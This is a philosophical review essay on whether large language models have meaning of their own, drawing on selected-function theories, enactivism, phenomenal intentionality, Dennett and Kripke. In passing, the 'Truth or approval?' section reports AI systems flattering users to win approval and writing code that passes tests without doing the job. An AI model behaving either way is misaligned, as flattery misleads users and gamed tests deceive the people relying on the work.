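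To separate the first two kinds, they imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A network learns from these recordings to predict the next few seconds. It would connect the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick, but like an LLM, it would only predict data that people had produced. So rich sensory connections don't guarantee reference.

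*The Vector Grounding Problem* (published version, 2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. LLMs can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote the training text. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have told them.

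The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly argue that post-training can satisfy it. In their simplest example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one, and training makes answers like it more likely. Inner states that help the model answer accurately survive this process because they carry information about the facts, so carrying that information becomes their function. When such a state leads the model to a false answer, the state has misrepresented something. Like the rabbit's alarm, the model doesn't have to be reliable.

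Grindrod objects that post-training is fairly marginal, and that it would be odd if it determined whether a model has intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that pretraining may explain why LLMs are so capable, but that capability is separate from meaning. A simple animal can have meaningful states without doing anything impressive. This is a good reply, but if no judge ever compared answers about a certain Finnish village, it is unclear why the model's states about that village would have the function of tracking it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* accordingly limits the claim to areas where post-training emphasised accuracy.

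### Is predicting words enough?

Coverage would be less of a problem if pretraining could also give a model's states functions that involve the world. Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin doubted it could. The training algorithm checks only whether the model predicted the right token, so it seems that a state can be wrong about text but not about a village.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that tracking the world is often the most efficient way to predict text. Suppose writers can express each of 1,000 facts in 10,000 ways. A network could memorise all 10 million sentences, or represent the 1,000 facts and learn how people phrase facts. Training favours the second method because it takes far fewer weights. Othello-GPT, for example, learned to represent the board because this helped it predict moves.

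A state in Othello-GPT can have the function of tracking the board even if it does so only as a means of predicting the next token. Similarly, the cells in our visual system that detect edges represent edges, even though they helped our ancestors find food and so have children. So Butlin's doubt isn't decisive where a network has formed a state that tracks something and persists because it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this claim only for some domains, most clearly games, because games have fixed pieces and strict rules, while ordinary text follows few strict rules. The argument also doesn't settle which of two worlds a state represents if both would have produced the same text, as with the octopus's two pairs of islands, so the theory still needs the causal history of the text.

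### Cameras and bodies

On this account, a system needs neither a camera nor a body to represent the world, and having them isn't enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the second point with CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches, so they doubt its states have functions that involve the world. This is hard to reconcile with what they say about Othello-GPT. If tracking the board to predict moves can give a state a function, tracking dogs to match pictures with captions should be able to as well.

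Their other example, SayCan, is more convincing. A language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, such as finding an apple and picking it up. The robot acts in the real world, but its successes and failures never change the language model, so connecting the model to a body adds nothing to the meaning of its states.

They contrast this with an agent that learned by acting in a simulated 3D world. When it looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The objects then changed places, and the agent received a reward if it followed an instruction to pick up a dax. Its training selected states for tracking daxes, even though the daxes were virtual. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and movements together, so training keeps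 some of their states because those states help the robot act successfully. Such robots are a clearer case than chatbots, because whether a robot has picked up an apple doesn't depend on what a judge believes about apples.

### Truth or approval?

Judges can be wrong. Suppose they compare answers to 1,000 questions and hold false beliefs about 50 of them. A model that always told the truth would please them 950 times, while one that always said what they believed would please them 1,000 times. Training on their choices favours the second model, so it may select states because they track what judges believe rather than what is true.

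Developers have seen a version of this problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

The frog example suggests a partial answer. Natural selection favoured frogs that left more offspring, but the frog's cells don't represent offspring, because they helped frogs reproduce by helping them find food. Likewise, if judges looked up the capital of Texas and preferred "Austin" because it was correct, the model's state helped it win approval by tracking the capital. On the 50 questions where the judges were mistaken, accuracy doesn't explain why the model won approval, and the state's function may be to match a common belief. So what a model's states represent may vary by topic, depending on how carefully the judges checked.

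If training made a model's state track what pleases people, that state would still be about people's reactions, which are outside the text. Rewarding approval therefore casts more doubt on whether a model's states are about the facts it seems to be discussing than on whether they are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such systems' contents may be partly "alien" and not match human concepts. They also dismiss traditional worries about indeterminate content as misguided in a scientific theory. That dismissal seems too quick here, because whether a model tracks truth or approval affects whether users should believe its answers.

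Some training rewards a model without relying on human opinion, such as when a program like Lean accepts its proof or when its code passes a set of tests. A model can't earn these rewards by flattery, although models sometimes write code that passes the tests without doing the job. But Lean would accept the same proof whatever the symbols stood for, as long as the axioms stayed the same, so its acceptance can't tie the symbols to particular objects. This may not matter much for numbers, if numbers are only positions in a structure, as some philosophers believe.

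Working code is a better case because whether a program sorts a list correctly depends on what happens when a computer runs it. Training can therefore select internal states because they track what the program will do. These states would be about events in a real machine, not just patterns in text. But success at writing such programs would not make the same model's word "coconut" about coconuts.

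### Whose standards are they?

In all these cases, people decided what to reward. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that an LLM's meaning comes from the people who write the training text, set the targets and interpret the outputs. If so, the meaning is still derived.

Deciding what to reward, however, differs from deciding what a state means. A mapmaker can make a blue line stand for a river by saying so in the key. In 2015, researchers used food rewards to train pigeons to distinguish images of malignant breast tissue from images of benign tissue. The researchers chose the task, but they didn't assign a meaning to anything in the pigeons' brains, and they might not have known which cells were involved. If some of those cells came to track signs of cancer, they would have kept doing so after everyone stopped interpreting the pigeons' pecks.

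Training is more like the pigeon's case than the map's. But the pigeon wanted the grain, and an LLM may have nothing comparable at stake. This difference matters to philosophers who think only a system that maintains itself has standards of its own. Teleological theories as such don't require a stake, because under them only the reason a state persists matters.

Another reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post objects that engineers also adjust ordinary automatic controllers, such as those in heating systems, until they work, so the controllers' internal states seem to have meaning of their own too. A defender can reply that when engineers calculate the settings in advance, the function comes from their intentions. But if engineers tune the settings by trial and error, the defender may have to accept that the controller has a state that is about temperature in its own right.

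That is less absurd on the theory's own terms than it would seem to Searle. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly deny that having meaningful states amounts to understanding, knowledge or consciousness. Cells that detect edges, for example, represent edges without understanding anything. Original intentionality of this kind may be common and fairly easy to have, so showing that an LLM has it would settle much less than people usually hope or fear.

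### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and destroys him, while by chance a dead tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. But evolution and learning never selected any of his states for anything. If meaning depends on such a history, he isn't thinking about the house, the friends or anything else.

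Davidson accepted this result, but many people take it as a reason to reject such theories. Swampman would behave exactly as Davidson did, and every cell in his brain would function the same way. It seems strange that a difference in their pasts could mean that one man has thoughts and the other doesn't.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a similar "Swamp LLM", a model whose random starting weights happen, by an extraordinary coincidence, to match those of a fully trained model. The two models would give the same answers with the same probabilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the untrained model's states would not be about anything, although even brief further training would begin to give them functions. In a second case, a model that has had only pretraining happens to end up with the weights of one that has also had post-training. They hold that it has whatever meaning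 pretraining can give it, but not the meaning that depends on post-training.

Neither testing a system's answers nor inspecting its circuits could therefore reveal whether it has meaning of this kind. A critic may object that such meaning makes no difference to what the system does. A defender can reply that it explains why the system answers correctly. The trained model does so because training kept the states that tracked the facts, while the Swamp LLM does so by luck. That difference is real, but it concerns how the system came to be organised, so it will not satisfy someone who wants meaning to affect what the system does next.

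Ordinary copies don't raise the problem. When a company runs the same model on thousands of machines, it copies weights that training shaped, so each copy has the right history, just as a newborn frog inherits eyes that selection shaped.

The two cases are alike in structure, but many people are sure that Swampman has thoughts, and far fewer would say the same of a network that got its weights by accident. Swampman breathes, gets hungry and presumably feels pain, so our confidence about him may depend more on his being alive and conscious than on what his inner states represent.

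## Does meaning of one's own require life or consciousness?

Swampman has no history of learning or evolution, yet many people feel sure he has thoughts. Two theories can explain why, because both base meaning on what he is like now rather than on his past. According to enactivism, meaning begins with living things, which have to keep themselves going or die, while according to the theory of phenomenal intentionality, it begins with conscious experience. On either theory, training alone can't give an LLM meaning of its own.

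### The bacterium and the sugar

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hans Jonas built his account of life on a difference between organisms and objects such as stones. An organism must constantly exchange matter with its surroundings or it dies. An animal, for example, has to eat, breathe and replace its own parts. Some of what happens around an organism therefore helps or harms it. Nothing helps or harms a stone in this way, because a stone doesn't have to do anything to remain a stone.

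*Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) combined Jonas's idea with a biological theory that Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had developed in the early 1970s. A system is *autopoietic*, or self-producing, if its parts keep regenerating the network of processes that makes them and also separate the system from its surroundings. The standard example is a single cell. Its chemistry makes the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that the chemistry can continue.

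Some bacteria swim in short, straight runs and tumble between them, which points them in random new directions. In water that has more sugar on one side, they tumble less often when the sugar level is higher than it was a few seconds earlier, so they drift towards the sugar.

Varela argued that sucrose has significance as food only because a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep itself going. Enactivists call this *sense-making*. They distinguish an organism's environment (the physical effects it receives) from its world (those effects as they matter to the organism).

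The bacterium can also make mistakes. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler showed that bacteria swim towards some chemicals that they can hardly use. An enactivist can call this a mistake by the bacterium's own standard, because the chemical does almost nothing to keep it alive. That standard doesn't depend on a history of selection, so a cell that chemists had just assembled would have it too. So would Swampman, since he would need food to stay alive.

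### Better and worse

In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a gap in this account. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a cell either keeps producing itself or doesn't. This separates life from death, but it doesn't explain how things can go better or worse for a living cell. Suppose a cell has a store of 10 units of energy, x, and each minute it burns 1 unit and takes in 0.5. Then

dx/dt = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5

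and the cell will die in 20 minutes. A cell that was only autopoietic could go on rebuilding itself as usual for 19 of them. It would be in danger, but nothing in it would register the danger.

Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*. An adaptive system close to the limit of what it can survive distinguishes changes that bring it closer to the limit from changes that take it further away, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second. An adaptive cell would respond to its falling store by moving, perhaps to a place where it takes in 1.5 units a minute and its store grows. Low sugar is now bad for the cell in a way that affects its behavior.

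A thermostat also responds when the temperature falls, but a person chose the temperature it maintains, and it keeps working if the room gets cold. The cell's limit comes from what the cell needs to exist. Evan Thompson argued in *Mind in Life* (2007) that life and mind share this basic organisation.

This is the most literal sense in which a system can sustain meaning from within. The sugar is food for the cell only as long as the cell's own activity keeps the cell going, and nobody else has to give the sugar that meaning. But whether a molecule is food also depends on the molecule, not only on the cell. An LLM's weights are more like the stone, since they can sit unchanged on a disk for years.

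Barrett objects that enactivists haven't explained what value is or what part it plays in sense-making, and questions whether a standard that only rules things out is enough. The standard of staying alive rules out starving, for example, but doesn't determine what an animal should do once it has eaten. This standard also fits some animals badly. Pacific salmon swim upriver, breed and die, so the river can't matter to them only because it keeps them alive. Theories based on selected functions can account for the salmon, because selection favours breeding.

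Weber and Varela also claim that even the simplest organisms have a subjective point of view. Jonas's reason was that we know striving from our own experience and can recognise it in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. Critics call this anthropomorphism, and the argument is weak because people also see striving in a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa. But enactivists can explain why sugar is good for a bacterium without claiming that it has a point of view, because a cell can have needs without having experiences.

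### Nothing at stake

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that LLMs have "nothing at stake". They reject the assumption that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture from enough data. On their view, language is something people do with their bodies, with each other and at some risk. One of their examples is "algospeak", the substitute words people use to get posts past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". Someone who writes "unalive" may lose an account if the moderation system catches it, while an LLM that writes it loses nothing. The example shows a real difference between people and LLMs, but it doesn't show that meaning depends on that difference.

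Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, cite an assessment of LLMs against three conditions for agency: a system must maintain itself as a distinct individual, have standards of its own, and itself regulate its dealings with its surroundings. According to this assessment, current generative AI fails because people keep the systems running and the penalty that shapes them in training comes from outside. Cuffari and colleagues conclude that LLMs have a structure that reflects purposes but no purposes of their own. For example, a chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely, whereas a friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired or start to worry.

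Other enactivists are more willing to say that LLMs use language. Wallis (2026) holds in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* that LLMs "do" language but don't understand it.

An artificial system might have something at stake. A warehouse robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low seems to fit Di Paolo's description of adaptivity. Enactivists can answer that a flat battery doesn't destroy the robot, which will work again once someone charges it, while a starved cell falls apart. The same answer would apply to a software agent that had to earn the money for its own servers, because someone could restart it from saved weights. Enactivists would find it much harder to exclude a machine that had to keep building and repairing its own body.

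Enactivists themselves have also loosened the link between autonomy and chemistry. Weber and Varela say that an animal as a whole isn't autopoietic in the way its cells are, and that its autonomy comes from how its nervous system is organised. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive Approach*, say that later work has extended the original theory of autopoiesis and perhaps departed from it. If a system can be autonomous without producing itself chemically, enactivism gives a reason to deny that today's LLMs have meaning of their own, but not to think that no machine could.

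### Computers that don't care

In 1979, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". The programs he had in mind struggled with sentences such as "The box was in the pen", because they couldn't work out that "pen" meant a playpen and not a fountain pen. LLMs handle such sentences easily. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) argues that the remark still applies to them, because caring would make a system's whole understanding different in kind, and isn't a part that engineers could add to an otherwise finished system.

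In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland told Pagondiotis that a state can be about something only if it can be right or wrong, depending on the thing itself. He gave the example of a scientific experiment that produces a result a theory rules out. Someone who didn't care about the conflict couldn't be a scientist, and a scientist who can't resolve it must sometimes be prepared to give up the whole theory. Haugeland thought that the original intentionality distinctive of people requires this kind of responsibility. That standard doesn't involve metabolism, but it is far more demanding than the enactivists', and bacteria don't meet it.

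He was confident that computers can't meet it either. People can refuse to follow a rule, he said, but a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. Yet in the same interview he answered Searle's Chinese room by appealing to the whole system, and that reply also works against his own argument. People can refuse to do things even though their neurons can't refuse to fire, so a processor's inability to refuse an instruction doesn't show that the whole system can't refuse.

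### From sugar to prime numbers

Suppose someone believes that 91 is prime. The belief is false, because 91 = 7 × 13, but it does their body no harm. So their need to stay alive can't be what makes it false.

Enactivists usually answer that people create new standards by interacting with each other. Cuffari and colleagues describe how people make meaning together, and how misunderstandings force them to adjust to one another. That is a plausible account of how our ancestors came to count and to argue about numbers. But if the standard for "prime" comes from a shared practice, it is unclear what metabolism contributes to it. An enactivist may say that only a being with something at stake can really take part in the practice, but someone who credits LLMs with meaning would reject that claim.

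Another difficulty is that caring doesn't determine content. Two quiz contestants may want the prize equally badly while one believes that 91 is prime and the other believes that it isn't. Something other than their stake in the prize must explain why their beliefs differ. Even in the bacterium, it is unclear whether the inner state that controls its swimming is about sugar, food or nothing. Many enactivists accept the last option and deny that bacteria represent anything. That is consistent, but sense-making then explains why things matter to an organism and leaves open what its thoughts are about, if it has any.

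### Experience as the source of meaning

When you see a tomato, it seems to you that something red and round is in front of you. According to Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who defended phenomenal intentionality in 2002, any being with exactly the same experience would also seem to see something red and round, even if it were a brain in a vat. The experience can be accurate or inaccurate without anyone interpreting it. On the strongest version of the theory, all original intentionality comes from experience.

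Horgan and Tienson argued that thinking comes with its own kind of experience too. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay, and switching between the readings seems to change your experience, although the words stay the same. This example is weaker than the tomato because your experience might change as a result of understanding the sentence differently, in which case the experience wouldn't be what gives the sentence its meaning.

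Searle defended a related claim, the "connection principle", that a state has original intentionality only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. He argued that we always think of a thing in some particular way. Someone who has never heard of chemistry may want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same substance. Searle thought that facts about behaviour or brain cells could never fully capture the difference between these two wants, but that it is clear from the person's own point of view. Behaviour does give some evidence, since someone who wants water will pick the bottle labelled "H₂O" only if they know the formula. Searle would answer that to use this evidence, we must already have interpreted the label and the choice.

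The table compares what three theories imply about whether a thing has states with meaning of their own.

| | Selected function | Self-maintenance | Conscious experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes, at least in the sense that sugar matters to it | Only if it is conscious |
| Swampman on his first morning | No | Yes | Yes, if he is conscious |
| An LLM after post-training | Yes, on some topics | No | Only if it is conscious |

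### Beliefs that nobody is experiencing

While you are fast asleep, you still believe that Paris is in France. If experience is the source of all original meaning, we need to explain how that belief is about Paris. Searle answers that the belief could become conscious. But a pill that would make you think of Paris isn't about Paris, so being able to produce a conscious thought isn't enough to give something meaning.

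Uriah Kriegel proposed in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011) that an unconscious state derives its content from how an ideal interpreter would read it. Angela Mendelovici holds in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018) that unconscious beliefs derive their content from the contents we are disposed to ascribe to ourselves. Both views are consistent, but they imply that nearly everything a person believes at a given moment has derived meaning, as a map does.

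Perception raises a similar problem. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when asked to guess where a light is, they point to it far more accurately than they would by chance. Some state in them tracks the light and can get its position wrong, though they apparently have no experience of seeing it. Someone who thinks meaning requires consciousness can say that this state only carries information, but then needs to explain why it isn't about the light when it guides the person's hand so well.

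Experience also doesn't seem to settle what a thought refers to, since people on Earth and Twin Earth could have the same experiences while thinking about different liquids. Horgan and Tienson can accept this, because on their view experience determines what would count as the thing a thought refers to, while the thinker's surroundings determine which thing meets that condition.

That works for water but less well for abstract thoughts. Descartes noticed that his mental picture of a figure with 1,000 sides was no different from his picture of one with 10,000, although he could easily think about either. A defender has to say that the two thoughts differ in some experience that isn't a picture, and people disagree about whether they notice any such experience. The theory also takes it as a basic fact that experiences are about things, so explaining how a physical system comes to have meaning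 would require explaining how it comes to be conscious.

### A conscious copier

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness isn't sufficient for meaning of one's own, even together with deliberate action. An LLM that turned out to be conscious therefore wouldn't necessarily understand what it writes. Krzanowski gives the example of a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but the result means nothing to the copier, even though an Egyptologist can read it. For meaning of its own, a system also needs commitments that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself, Krzanowski concludes.

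This is a good argument against the common assumption. An LLM could have some kind of experience while its words meant as little to it as the hieroglyphs mean to the copier. But the example doesn't refute phenomenal intentionality. The copier has thoughts about the pen, the papyrus and the shapes of the signs, and the theory is only that conscious experiences have meaning, not that every mark a conscious person makes does. To refute it, Krzanowski would need a being that has experiences but no states that are about anything. A vague feeling of gloom might be a better starting point, since it doesn't seem to be about anything in particular.

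Krzanowski also denies that current LLMs have the necessary commitments, arguing that they only optimise probabilities. But that describes how they are trained, not what they learned from training. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found, in experiments with tasks resembling invented languages, that LLMs go beyond superficial patterns in text, although such patterns still influence their writing too much. Krzanowski accepts that commitments might in principle emerge from a sufficiently complex organisation, so his conclusion about LLMs depends on what researchers find inside them.

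*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) defends a stricter view, on which commitments themselves require consciousness. It distinguishes taking part in a norm from being a tool of people who do. A reward during training changes a model, but the model can't treat the reward as a reason and reject it. If that is right, consciousness is necessary for this kind of meaning, even though Krzanowski's copier shows it isn't enough. But the paper assumes that nothing unconscious could weigh reasons, and someone who thinks weighing reasons depends on inner organisation will want an argument for this.

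### Understanding without experience

*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) argues that consciousness isn't necessary for understanding. It distinguishes the structure of meaning, which is how concepts relate in different contexts, from the experience of that meaning. It claims that a system understands if it responds to the structure, and that LLMs do this.

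They illustrate this with groups in algebra. Évariste Galois introduced the concept consciously, but others later discovered many consequences he had never thought of. This shows that a concept's consequences don't depend on anyone's being aware of them, but not that a system without consciousness can understand the concept. The number 91 was divisible by 7 before anyone could count, when nobody understood that it was.

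Their example from everyday speech is more relevant. When we talk, the words often seem to arrive by themselves, and we aren't aware of how we put the sentence together. So people don't need to experience every step of using language to understand it. But the speaker is conscious throughout and can usually stop to think about what was said, so the example doesn't show that something that is never conscious could understand language.

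Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi also appeal to quantum physics. They rank the words of a text by how common they are, treat a word's rank as its energy, E, and report that the number of times it occurs follows the Bose–Einstein formula for certain quantum particles,

N(E) = 1 / (Ae^(E/B) − 1)

where A and B are constants. They find this in texts by people and by LLMs, and take it as a sign that both organise meaning in a similar way. But when A is close to 1 and E is small compared with B, e^(E/B) is roughly 1 + E/B, so

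N(E) ≈ B/E

This means roughly that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern linguists have long known as Zipf's law. In 1957, the psychologist George Miller showed that random typing produces nearly the same pattern if we count the strings between spaces as words. The pattern is therefore very weak evidence of meaning. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi admit that a program that pasted old texts together would produce it too, and say that their main argument doesn't depend on the physics.

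That argument depends on how they define understanding. If understanding means responding to the structure of meaning, it doesn't require consciousness, and their definition is reasonable for many purposes. Lin similarly says that current LLMs have substantial functional understanding in some areas, but lack the body, continuous learning and stable inner state that would support an understanding based on experience. But a defender of phenomenal intentionality can agree that an LLM responds to all these relations and still deny that its states are about anything. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi reply that this confuses meaning with access to meaning, but their reply assumes that there is meaning to access.

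They also say that if a system reproduced every behaviour that goes with understanding, we would have no grounds for calling it a mere simulation. Block's lookup machine is a counterexample for conversation. They probably wouldn't credit it with understanding, since they agree with Searle that the original Chinese room understands nothing because its rules are fixed and crude. So they can't rely on behaviour alone, and the case for understanding without consciousness has to rest on a system's internal organisation.

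## Is there a fact about meaning beyond what an interpreter can read into behaviour?

Selected function, self-maintenance and conscious experience are competing explanations of how a state can have meaning that nobody gave it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett believed that our thoughts have no more original meaning than the states of a vending machine, and so there was nothing to explain.

Dennett's view starts from how we predict behaviour. You can often predict a chess computer's next move without knowing its program, by assuming that it wants to win and asking what a good player would do. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Chandaria and colleagues note that he thought evolution had disposed people to take this stance towards anything that seems to act rationally,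 because it helps us predict its behaviour.

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is just to behave in complex ways that are best explained by attributing beliefs and desires. In the version Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. Someone who takes an umbrella to work may want to stay dry and believe it will rain, or may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. The action fits both readings, but watching the person for a few weeks would probably rule out the second.

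*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* notes that critics have often objected that we can choose whether to adopt a stance, but not what someone else believes. Interpretationists can answer that we also can't choose whether the stance helps us predict behaviour. You can say that a rock wants to stay where it is, but this predicts nothing you couldn't already predict from its weight. On this view, a hermit whom nobody ever interprets still has beliefs, because anyone who did interpret the hermit's behaviour would find the pattern in it.

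### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's best-known example is the "two-bitser", the coin detector in an American drinks machine. ("Two bits" is slang for a quarter.) When a quarter goes in, the detector enters a state, Q, that we can read as "this is a quarter". Certain metal slugs also put it into Q, and the device responds to them exactly as it does to quarters. These responses count as mistakes only because the makers and owners wanted it to detect quarters.

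Someone then ships the machine to Panama. From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine can't tell the two coins apart. Suppose the local Pepsi franchise chose this machine because it detects quarter-balboas. The same physical state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and American quarters now count as slugs, although nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine had reached Panama by accident, that state wouldn't mean anything when it accepted its first quarter-balboa.

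Dennett's opponents accept all this about vending machines but think people are different. Suppose someone secretly moves Jones to a planet with schmorses, animals that only a biologist with special equipment could tell from horses, and he looks at one through a window. According to Searle, Dretske and Fodor, there is a fact about whether he wrongly believes he is seeing a horse or correctly believes he is seeing a schmorse, even if nobody could discover it. Dennett thought we should treat Jones like the machine. Once we have considered what his state is for and how well each reading explains his behaviour, there may be no further fact about which belief he has.

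He argued for this with another story. You want to see the 25th century, so you go into hibernation until 2401 and build a robot to protect your capsule. You can't foresee every danger, so the robot has to learn, make its own plans and bargain with other robots. The argument then goes:

1. If artefacts have only derived meaning, so does the robot, however clever it is.
2. Natural selection produced us much as you produced the robot. In Richard Dawkins's phrase, we are "survival machines" for our genes.
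3. So our meaning is derived too, from the process that produced us.
4. That process has no mind and left no instructions. When two readings of a state fit its history equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct.

Dennett concluded that a shopping list in your head has no more original meaning than one on paper.

This conclusion depends on an ambiguity in "derived". The paper list means what it does because people read and use it that way. Natural selection doesn't read or use anything, so our thoughts have an outside cause but don't get their meaning from anyone's interpretation. Someone could accept the comparison with the robot and conclude that the robot has original meaning too. Dretske told Dennett something close to this. He thought an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when it was made.

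Dennett's claim that some questions about meaning have no answer is harder to dismiss. Suppose a tribe uses the word "glug" for methane, the only explosive gas it has met in its marshes. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it "glug" too. It is hard to see what could make this either correct or mistaken.

Searle would appeal to what thinkers know from the inside about their conscious thoughts. This works better for pain than for glug, since introspection would not tell the tribe's members what they mean by the word. Dretske appealed to what a creature learned to detect. Fodor and Dennett objected that no clear moment separates the period when a state is acquiring its meaning from the period when it can be wrong.

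Fodor himself appealed to a one-way dependence. A cow on a dark night may make you think "horse", but only because horses do, and horses would still make you think "horse" even if cows never did. Dennett replied that this doesn't explain why you mean "horse" and not "horse or something very like one".

### Plus or quus?

In 1982, Saul Kripke raised a similar doubt about the plus sign, whose meaning seems much more definite. He presented it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*), so philosophers often attribute it to an imaginary author called Kripkenstein.

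As Verheggen explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, we are to suppose that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you should have said 5, because in the past you used "+" to mean not plus but *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

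The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but challenges you to find a fact about yourself that makes it true that you meant plus.

| What might settle it | The sceptic's reply |
|---|---|
| Your past answers | Plus and quus agree on all of them |
| A rule you learned, such as putting two heaps together and counting | Perhaps by "count" you meant "quount", which gives 5 if either heap has 57 or more |
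| How you are disposed to answer | You have no disposition for numbers too long to take in, and some of your dispositions are mistakes |
| What it feels like to mean plus | A feeling doesn't determine the answer to a new sum |

The most tempting candidate for a fact that fixes what people mean is their disposition to answer, but this view makes it hard to account for systematic mistakes. Suppose a pupil always forgets to carry and so answers 115 when asked for 68 + 57. We want to say that the pupil means plus and gets the sum wrong. If what people mean is determined by the answers they are disposed to give, the pupil means some other function and has answered correctly.

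The problem extends beyond arithmetic. PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* raises the same question about what makes "table" a word for tables. In response to the problem, Kripke gave up looking for a fact about the individual. On his account, we say that Jones means plus when his answers agree with everyone else's, and this practice is useful even if no fact underlies it. But a whole community's past sums also fit both functions. Wright (1984) accepts that a community is no better able than a lone speaker to make meaning objective, and that its practice supports only a "thinner" notion of correctness.

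### Would reading the circuit settle it?

Researchers have found the neurons that Llama uses to add, which helps answer the sceptic. A network that computed quus would need some way of treating numbers of 57 and above differently. Researchers could look for it and test the network on larger numbers, and so rule out quus as a description of what the network does, at least over the range they tested.

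But what the network does may not be what it is supposed to do. We call some of Llama's sums mistakes because we assume it was adding. Some more complicated function matches every answer it gave, including the ones we call mistakes, and if Llama was computing that function, it made no mistakes. Kripke made the same point about calculating machines. Whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, so we can't tell from its gears alone.

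Training could provide a standard of correctness. If training kept Llama's addition circuit because it produced correct sums, then the circuit's wrong sums are failures. A sceptic can reply that the training text contained no sums beyond a certain length, so a version of quus that differs from plus only beyond that length fits the training history equally well. We can answer that the circuit contains nothing that switches to a different rule at that length. The sceptic will say that choosing plus over quus for this reason reflects a preference for simple descriptions and doesn't establish a fact about meaning.

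Together, the mechanism and the history therefore rule out almost every reading anyone would seriously propose. They don't provide the kind of fact the sceptic demands, but a brain scan and a biography wouldn't provide it for a person either. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) point out that if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, this wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

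So nobody can use Kripke's puzzle to deny meaning to machines alone, because if it succeeds, people don't have meaning from within either. The argument may also undermine itself, since if no words mean anything, the sceptic's words don't either. Many philosophers think it must contain a flaw, though they disagree about where.

### From an answer to a mind

Cappelen and Dever conclude from ordinary conversations that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start from the observation that if you ask it for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. The rest follows from connections that we rely on with people:

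- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
- Anything with intentions has goals.

They treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what constitutes one, so the mere possibility of a lookup machine that talks sensibly doesn't refute their argument.

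Their defence of the starting point is weaker. They argue that people detect minds with a success rate "well over 99%", since we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. They add that even ELIZA didn't fool people for long. But a coin detector can reject every button and accept every quarter, and still wrongly accept balboas. Until recently we had almost no practice with things that had learned from billions of sentences written by people, so we can't infer from our record with refrigerators how well we judge LLMs.

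The argument also depends heavily on the word "answers". A pocket calculator reliably answers questions about sums, but few people would infer that it has intentions. Cappelen and Dever could reply that ChatGPT also makes suggestions, tells jokes and takes back its mistakes. That is a reasonable distinction, but it makes the whole range of behaviour the evidence for a mind, rather than the answer about Paris.

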